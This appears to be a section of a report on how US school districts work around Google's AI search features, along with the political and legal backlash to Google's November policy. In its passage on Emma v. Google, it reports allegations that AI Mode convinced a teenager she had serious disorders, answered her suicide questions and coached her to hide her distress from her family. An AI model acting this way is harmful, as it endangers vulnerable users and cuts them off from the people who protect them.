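One school's block on AI Overviews failed twice within a month. On 24 March, Thavrani (2026), in *Safe Docs Not blocking AI Overview despite the setting being on*, told xFanatical, which makes the commercial extension Safe Doc, that students could see AI Overviews again even though the setting to block them was on. The extension was still hiding AI Mode. xFanatical reproduced the fault within an hour and had a fix the next day, but said it could take up to three business days to reach every device.

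On 15 April Thavrani reported the same problem. This time xFanatical could not reproduce it, and its product manager suggested that Google might be gradually rolling out a new version of Search. If so, an extension could work on the vendor's computers but fail on a student's, and the district might not know until someone checked.

### Asking Google for links only

A district can instead change the search before it reaches Google, with software that applies the links-only "web" filter automatically every time.

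If the student searches for "mitochondria" this way, the browser requests web results from Google, which returns a list of links. The page has no overview, so the extension has nothing to remove and the student sees no flash. The student also loses everything else on a normal results page that isn't a link, so they have to open a website to find a diagram.

This method does not remove AI Mode, which needs a separate block. It would also fail if Google withdrew the filter, changed how browsers request it, or put AI text on the links-only page. Another extension, listed by Mozilla (2026), forces web results and also hides any AI panel that appears, apparently because its developer didn't want to depend on the filter alone.

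Adding "-ai" to a search is a cruder way to change the request. The minus sign makes Google leave out pages containing the word "ai", as the Firefox developer points out. This hardly affects a search about mitochondria, but it would ruin a search for an essay on AI regulation. The trick may also be unreliable. In *Stop Google AI Overview on school devices*, a petition started in August 2026, an anonymous student wrote that "-ai", swear words and a change to the page's address had all stopped working. The petition had one signature, and Eng still described "-ai" as working in November. Google may treat some searches or users differently.

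Nate Geer, who coordinates technology at the Carey School in San Mateo, California, replied to Thavrani in March that he had blocked AI Overviews with Google's admin controls. He did not name the setting, but advised others to "just ask Gemini" how to do it. Google has no switch for AI Overviews, so he may have used the controls to force links-only results, or he may have blocked more of Search than he realised.

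### Blocking the addresses AI Mode uses

AI Mode has its own web addresses, which a district can block on its Chromebooks or network. This stops students from opening the chatbot-style search and does not affect ordinary results. It does not remove AI Overviews, because they are part of the normal results page, and blocking that page's address would block the links too. This may be why Los Angeles removed AI Mode well before it removed AI Overviews.

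The student who started the August petition attended a school that had blocked AI Mode but left AI Overviews visible. The student considered the two "basically the same thing". AI Mode also lets students ask follow-up questions, but a student who only wants an answer to copy may not need to.

A school administrator wrote in *Feature Request*, a Google forum discussion, that Google's support staff had confirmed AI Mode had no admin control. The administrator had already blocked the Gemini app and complained that students could reach a similar chatbot from every search page. Another user suggested blocking addresses but warned that this was "not granular" and could affect regular search.

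Google could unintentionally defeat a block on AI Mode's web address if it answered follow-up questions on the ordinary results page instead of sending students there. It has already moved in that direction. McGill University's *Experts* (2026) reports that in May Google redesigned the search box to work more like a conversation and stopped prompting users to choose a search mode. AI Mode still had its own tab when Common Sense Media tested Search that summer, so there was still something separate to block.

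### Filters from other companies

Districts that don't want to maintain their own tools can buy one. Securly, which sells web filters and student-monitoring software to schools, said on 4 November that its filter now blocked AI Overviews as well as AI Mode. The company was describing its own product, and the announcement came one day after Google gave many districts a reason to buy it.

Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, told Rubin that Google had honestly tried to respond to schools that wanted a choice. The size of the reaction surprised her because, for decades, "we've been having to hack all of these pieces" to make them suitable for schools. She is right that schools have long relied on filters. But her company earns money from that work, so she has less reason than a district to mind that Google leaves it to others.

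xFanatical also sells its product as an answer to the missing switch. In xFanatical's *Turning Off AI Overviews In Google Search Using Safe Doc*, it says an administrator needs to install the extension and add a short setting in Google's Admin console. It supports this with a "real-life example" about a Mrs Watkins and a Mr Taylor, but names no school. Thavrani's messages are better evidence, since they come from a customer who confirmed that the March repair worked and then reported the failure in April. Jason Huang, who runs xFanatical, signs his messages as a Google Cloud technology partner, so a company that works with Google is selling schools a way to hide Google's summaries.

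Like the Niles tool, a filter built as an extension can break when Google changes the page, but the vendor fixes it once for all its customers. It can also miss new features, such as Guided Learning, until the vendor adds them to the filter.

### Changing the search engine

The more drastic option is to stop using Google for search. When a student types "mitochondria" into the browser's address bar, the browser sends it to the default search engine, which an administrator can change. Jack Kelanic said Los Angeles could make this change overnight. A redesign of Google's results page would not affect this setting, because students would no longer use that page.

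Students can still search on Google's site after a district changes the default search engine, so today the district would also have to block that site. The November policy should make this easier, because a district could leave Search off and send students to another search engine.

A district that switches search engines may still get AI answers from the new one. DuckDuckGo, which a New York lawmaker cited as an example, lets users opt out of AI, but a district would want to set that choice for every student and would depend on the company to keep offering it. Ortutay and colleagues wrote that districts were considering dropping Google products entirely unless they got a permanent way around the AI. The named districts have been more cautious. New York and Chicago had said they were looking at other search engines, but none of the three largest districts had announced a switch by early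 December.

### If Search is off for the account

An extension, a links-only view or a filter is useful only if students can open Google Search. Under the November policy, students whose accounts have Search turned off will see neither summaries nor links. Any district, including Chicago, New York and Los Angeles, would have to turn Search on before using these methods.

| Method | AI Overviews | AI Mode | If Search is off |
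|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Hidden after the page loads | Hidden if the extension covers it | No results to clean up |
| Links-only results | Absent from the page | Still there without another block | Unavailable |
| Address block | Still visible | Blocked | No longer needed |
| Third-party filter | Hidden, according to vendors | Blocked, according to vendors | No results to clean up |
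| Different search engine | Gone, though the new engine may have its own AI | Gone if students cannot open Google | Still works |

The last column is somewhat uncertain because Google has not explained how it will enforce the block. If Google ties the block only to the school account, a student who searches at home without signing in will still be able to use Google, including its AI.

### Whether AI can be separated from Search

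The workarounds disprove part of Google's claim that it cannot separate AI from Search. The Fairfax and Niles extensions are weaker evidence than the other workarounds because they only hide text Google has already produced.

The "web" filter is stronger evidence because Google itself supplies the page without a summary. If Google means that it cannot give a student search results without an AI-written answer, it is wrong, because anyone can already get them by choosing the filter for each search. Schools are asking Google to make that choice permanent for their accounts. The filter does not show whether Google's servers skip writing the summary or write it and leave it out, but a student sees the same page either way.

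Google's claim is more plausible if it means that AI now does much of the processing that produces the links. McGill University described the redesigned search engine as "entirely powered" by a Gemini model from 26 May. If that is literally true, Gemini may help interpret the word "mitochondria" and choose the links even when no summary appears. Google might then have to maintain an older system to offer search with no AI at all. However, McGill was summarising an announcement in order to offer its experts to journalists, and it did not explain how the ranking works.

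Few parents were asking for Google's AI not to process their children's questions at all. That would require a different service from Google, which no extension can provide.

Districts would also prefer Google to do the work. If Google offered a version of Search without summaries for school accounts, it would have to keep that version working when it redesigned the page. An extension works only in browsers the district manages, and the district or its vendor has to notice when Google changes the page and repair the extension. Patricia Burch, an education professor at the University of Southern California, told Rubin that companies settle such matters when they design a product, well before a district signs a contract. She thought Google's concessions had come "very late in the game".

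### Decisions in other districts

By early December, Cambridge Public Schools in Massachusetts had not publicly said whether it would turn Search on, and no outlet had reported a decision. The November rally in Cambridge is little evidence of the district's view, because organisers chose cities with Google offices and some of the people there may have had children in other districts. Niles had not announced a decision on the policy either, though its extension gives it an obvious way to accept Search and hide the AI.

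No named district had said it would turn Search on because it wanted students to have AI Overviews. Districts content with AI Overviews have had little reason to say so, since Search still works under the old settings and reporters have mostly looked for objections. Some of these districts may turn Search on when Google requires them to choose.

Utah is the most likely place to find districts that would accept Gemini but not want an AI summary above every search. Utah Policy's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support* describes a partnership between Google and the state's board of education that offers AI tools to about 680,000 students starting in the 2026–27 school year. The board wants to personalise teaching and prepare students for a more digital workforce. The agreement doesn't cover Search, and each district decides whether to use Gemini, where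 a teacher can set the task.

One school librarian's experience only partly supports the educational case for leaving the summaries on. Kordeliski told K-12 Dive that an AI Overview had suggested carrying rocks in your pocket to overcome an iron deficiency. Students become "a little wary", she said, when an error they didn't check ends up in a presentation. That is a useful lesson for a teenager who will see AI Overviews at home. But she also said that students get frustrated by the extra work of finding out what is wrong with a summary.

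## Lawmakers, regulators and the lawsuit over AI Mode

Members of Congress responded to the November policy mostly with letters, which Google does not have to act on. The letters came from individual members, who cannot force a company to hand over documents as a congressional committee can. Rulings in two lawsuits could eventually bind Google, but both cases are at an early stage.

### Letters from Congress

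The first letter came before the policy. On 21 October, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, sent nine questions to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They asked about Google's AI in schools, its research into possible harm to children, and its safeguards for students and teachers. Keith (2026) reported in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* that the senators were worried about children coming to depend on AI for schoolwork and emotional support. They wanted answers by 2 November, the day Chris Phillips briefed reporters on the new policy.

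In response to the policy, Blumenthal wrote on X that Google was "more concerned with forcing Gemini into schools than enabling students to succeed". Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, called the policy "extortion", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google K-12 Plan Tying Search to AI Opt-In Draws Backlash, TechCrunch Reports* (2026). Blumenthal's charge doesn't fit the Gemini chatbot, which Google had just promised to leave off by default. It fits the AI features in Search better, since they run on Gemini models.

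Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Pichai on 9 November, two days before the rally in Cambridge. CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) reported that he demanded Google reverse the policy. EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026) reported that he also asked whether Google would let schools switch off the AI features and keep Search, and requested its research on the features' safety and their effects on students' mental health. The option to keep Search without the AI features was the protesters' main demand. Three weeks later, Google had not changed the policy.

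The largest group wrote on 1 December. Becca Balint of Vermont, Greg Casar of Texas and Pramila Jayapal of Washington, all Democrats in the House of Representatives, led nearly 40 members of Congress in asking two federal agencies to investigate Google. Charles (2026), in *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*, quoted their requests:

- They asked the Department of Justice to find out whether Google is exploiting its dominance in search "to entrench its AI products" and keep rivals from challenging that dominance.
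- They asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look more broadly at how large technology companies affect students, including whether the companies have acted unfairly or deceptively or broken privacy rules.

Both agencies can investigate and sue companies, so this letter could have more effect than the others. But neither agency has to act on it, and both are part of a Republican administration.

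Balint, Casar and Jayapal also wrote to Pichai that day, asking him to "allow students access to search without requiring AI capability". They also asked what data Google's education tools collect and how the company protects students from cognitive decline, emotional dependence and worse results at school. Newly elected members, who take their seats in January, sent Google a separate letter, according to a press release from Casar carried by Targeted News Service.

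On the same day, Shekar Krishnan, a New York City Council member, wrote on X that he and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had sent Google a letter and would hold an oversight hearing. He did not give a date for the hearing.

### Emma v. Google

The parents of a 13-year-old North Carolina girl, whom the family's lawyers call Emma, are suing Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in Santa Clara County Superior Court, the California state court for Google's home county. AFP's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) described the lawsuit as the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI on Chromebooks. The family's account is unproven, and no court had ruled on any part of it when Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) appeared on 6 November.

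Sources disagree about when the family sued. The family's lawyers give the date as 4 November in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). But AFP and The New York Times, the latter in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), say the family sued on Monday 2 November. Bot Mutiny offered the most likely explanation, that the lawyers filed the complaint on the 2nd and announced it on the 4th. In that case the family sued the day before Google announced the November policy, so the lawsuit was not a response to it.

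Emma was a straight-A student with no history of mental illness, according to the complaint. AI Mode appeared when she ran an ordinary search on her school Chromebook, and in December 2025 she began using it heavily. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, often late into the night. Many were about anxiety, depression and suicide, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026).

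The family alleges that the chatbot convinced Emma she had several serious psychological disorders, answered her questions about suicide, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. On 17 March, monitoring software from another company flagged a document in her school account, and her parents intervened in time. They allege that Google's own products never alerted anyone.

The family's lawyers say the school had misconfigured the software, so even the alert that worked went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier. The counsellor then contacted the parents. Google could argue that the school and its software supplier were responsible for watching over students. In partial answer, the lawyers say that people with ordinary Google accounts can read complete records of their conversations with its AI, but that Google withholds those records for student accounts, so parents and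 schools cannot check them.

### The product-defect theory

The family is suing over AI Mode as a defective product. Under California law, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design even if it took reasonable care. If the court accepts that AI Mode is a product under this rule, the family could win the design claim without proving that Google was careless. Google can argue that it isn't one, since courts developed these rules for physical goods.

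The family also accuses Google of negligence, failing to warn of the danger, fraudulent concealment and inflicting emotional distress. The failure-to-warn claim rests partly on the parents' statement that they did not know their daughter had access to Gemini.

To prove concealment, the family's lawyers need to show what Google knew. They allege that Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin knew that Gemini 3 Flash, the model released in December 2025, was dangerous, but rushed it out to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite tests by KORA, a nonprofit research initiative, in which the model failed dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health and passed only three. Those results are evidence that the model was poor, but they don't show that Google's executives knew about the problem before the release. The family would have to establish that from internal documents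 or testimony.

Another claim relies on California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026. Emma's heavy use began in December 2025, so the law may not cover her earliest conversations. The court would also have to decide whether a chat feature inside a search engine counts as a companion chatbot.

Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. The family says Emma's crisis began in the same month as her heavy use of AI Mode. The chatbot could have caused the crisis, or Emma could have turned to it more often because she was already becoming unwell. Her messages, which span several months, could help a court work out which came first. Common Sense Media's finding that AI Mode usually offered a hotline is less useful here, because its researchers began testing two months after the crisis and did not study Emma's conversations.

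In their press release, the lawyers do not name a sum of money or ask for a particular change to Google's products. Plaintiffs in personal-injury suits like this one usually seek damages, which would compensate one family without requiring Google to offer schools a version of Search without AI.

The November policy would change one part of Emma's story, because students would no longer come across AI Mode by accident in districts that had never turned Search on. AI Mode would still be available in districts that had turned Search on, unless they found their own way to block it.

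### The class action in Texas

On 1 December parents from eight states filed a second suit, in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want the court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini technology from its education products, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). They are not asking for money. The suit is a class action on behalf of American students and their parents, but a judge must first agree that the parents who filed it can represent that group.

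The EdTech Law Center, which represents Emma, is one of four organisations bringing the case. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) sets out their argument that Google knowingly supplied schools with defective products and used its dominance in education to make schools use AI. The lawyers cite the November policy as an example but, like some early news reports, wrongly imply that a school must also accept the Gemini chatbot to keep Search.

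The parents are asking for much more than the Google employees who signed the petition did. If the parents won, even districts that had chosen Gemini would lose it, including any in Utah that take up the state's agreement with Google. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, said that parents "deserve to have a say" in their children's education, but parents who like their district's use of Gemini might feel that the court had taken away their say.

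It is less clear that the order would help a school that only wants ordinary search results. Google's Admin console lists Search under additional services, outside the core package of school apps. An order about "education products" might therefore not cover AI Overviews, unless the court decided that Search counts as one when students use it at school.

Google said it would review the claims. "We give schools and educators control over the technology in their classrooms," it told the AP, adding that it designs its tools to support learning and not to "maximize screen time or engagement". The point about control is a good answer about the Gemini chatbot, which administrators can refuse, but it doesn't address the complaint about AI Overviews.

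### The competition-law question

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, wrote that the policy showed the danger of letting "an unregulated monopolist" control "an essential service", Ortutay reported. Khan also pointed out that several courts had already found that Google broke antitrust law. The House members and the lawyers in Texas likewise accuse Google of using its dominance to push AI into schools.

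The closest legal category is tying. Google's critics would generally have to show that it has market power in search, that it makes schools take a separate product along with Search, and that this affects a substantial amount of trade in the second product. A court may also weigh the benefits of the bundle against the harm to competition.

Critics can easily show the condition because Phillips stated it himself. Market power is harder to show for schools than for the public. Google dominates search in general, but Los Angeles's chief information officer said his district could change its default search engine overnight.

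The main difficulty is proving that there are two products. Schools clearly want Search without AI Overviews, but it's harder to imagine anyone wanting AI Overviews without a search engine. Google can argue that the summaries are an improvement to Search, like maps or spelling corrections. According to former Google employee Tracy Pizzo, a judge had recently accepted a similar argument when dismissing the publishers' cases.

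The House members suggested a more promising second product, AI tutoring. Schools can buy tutoring software from many companies, and the members accused Google of using its search engine to "leap-frog" those competitors with Guided Learning. But they said Google was forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom, while the November policy ties AI to Search, which a school can refuse and still use Classroom. Their argument would be stronger if they could show that schools stopped buying other tutoring programs because Guided Learning came with Search.

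The case is even harder to make because schools don't pay Google for each search, so nobody can point to a higher bill caused by the AI. Critics would have to show another kind of harm, such as lost sales for competitors or worse service for students. A free product can still raise a tying problem. In 2001 a federal appeals court declined to treat Microsoft's bundling of its free web browser with Windows as automatically illegal, but sent the question back to a lower court to weigh the harm against the benefits. The government then dropped the tying claim.

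The Justice Department could instead examine whether Google is protecting its search monopoly, as the House members asked. That case would not require proof of two separate products, but the November policy fits it poorly because it gives schools a reason to try other search engines. The members' request to the FTC avoids both problems, since the agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that a company has a monopoly.
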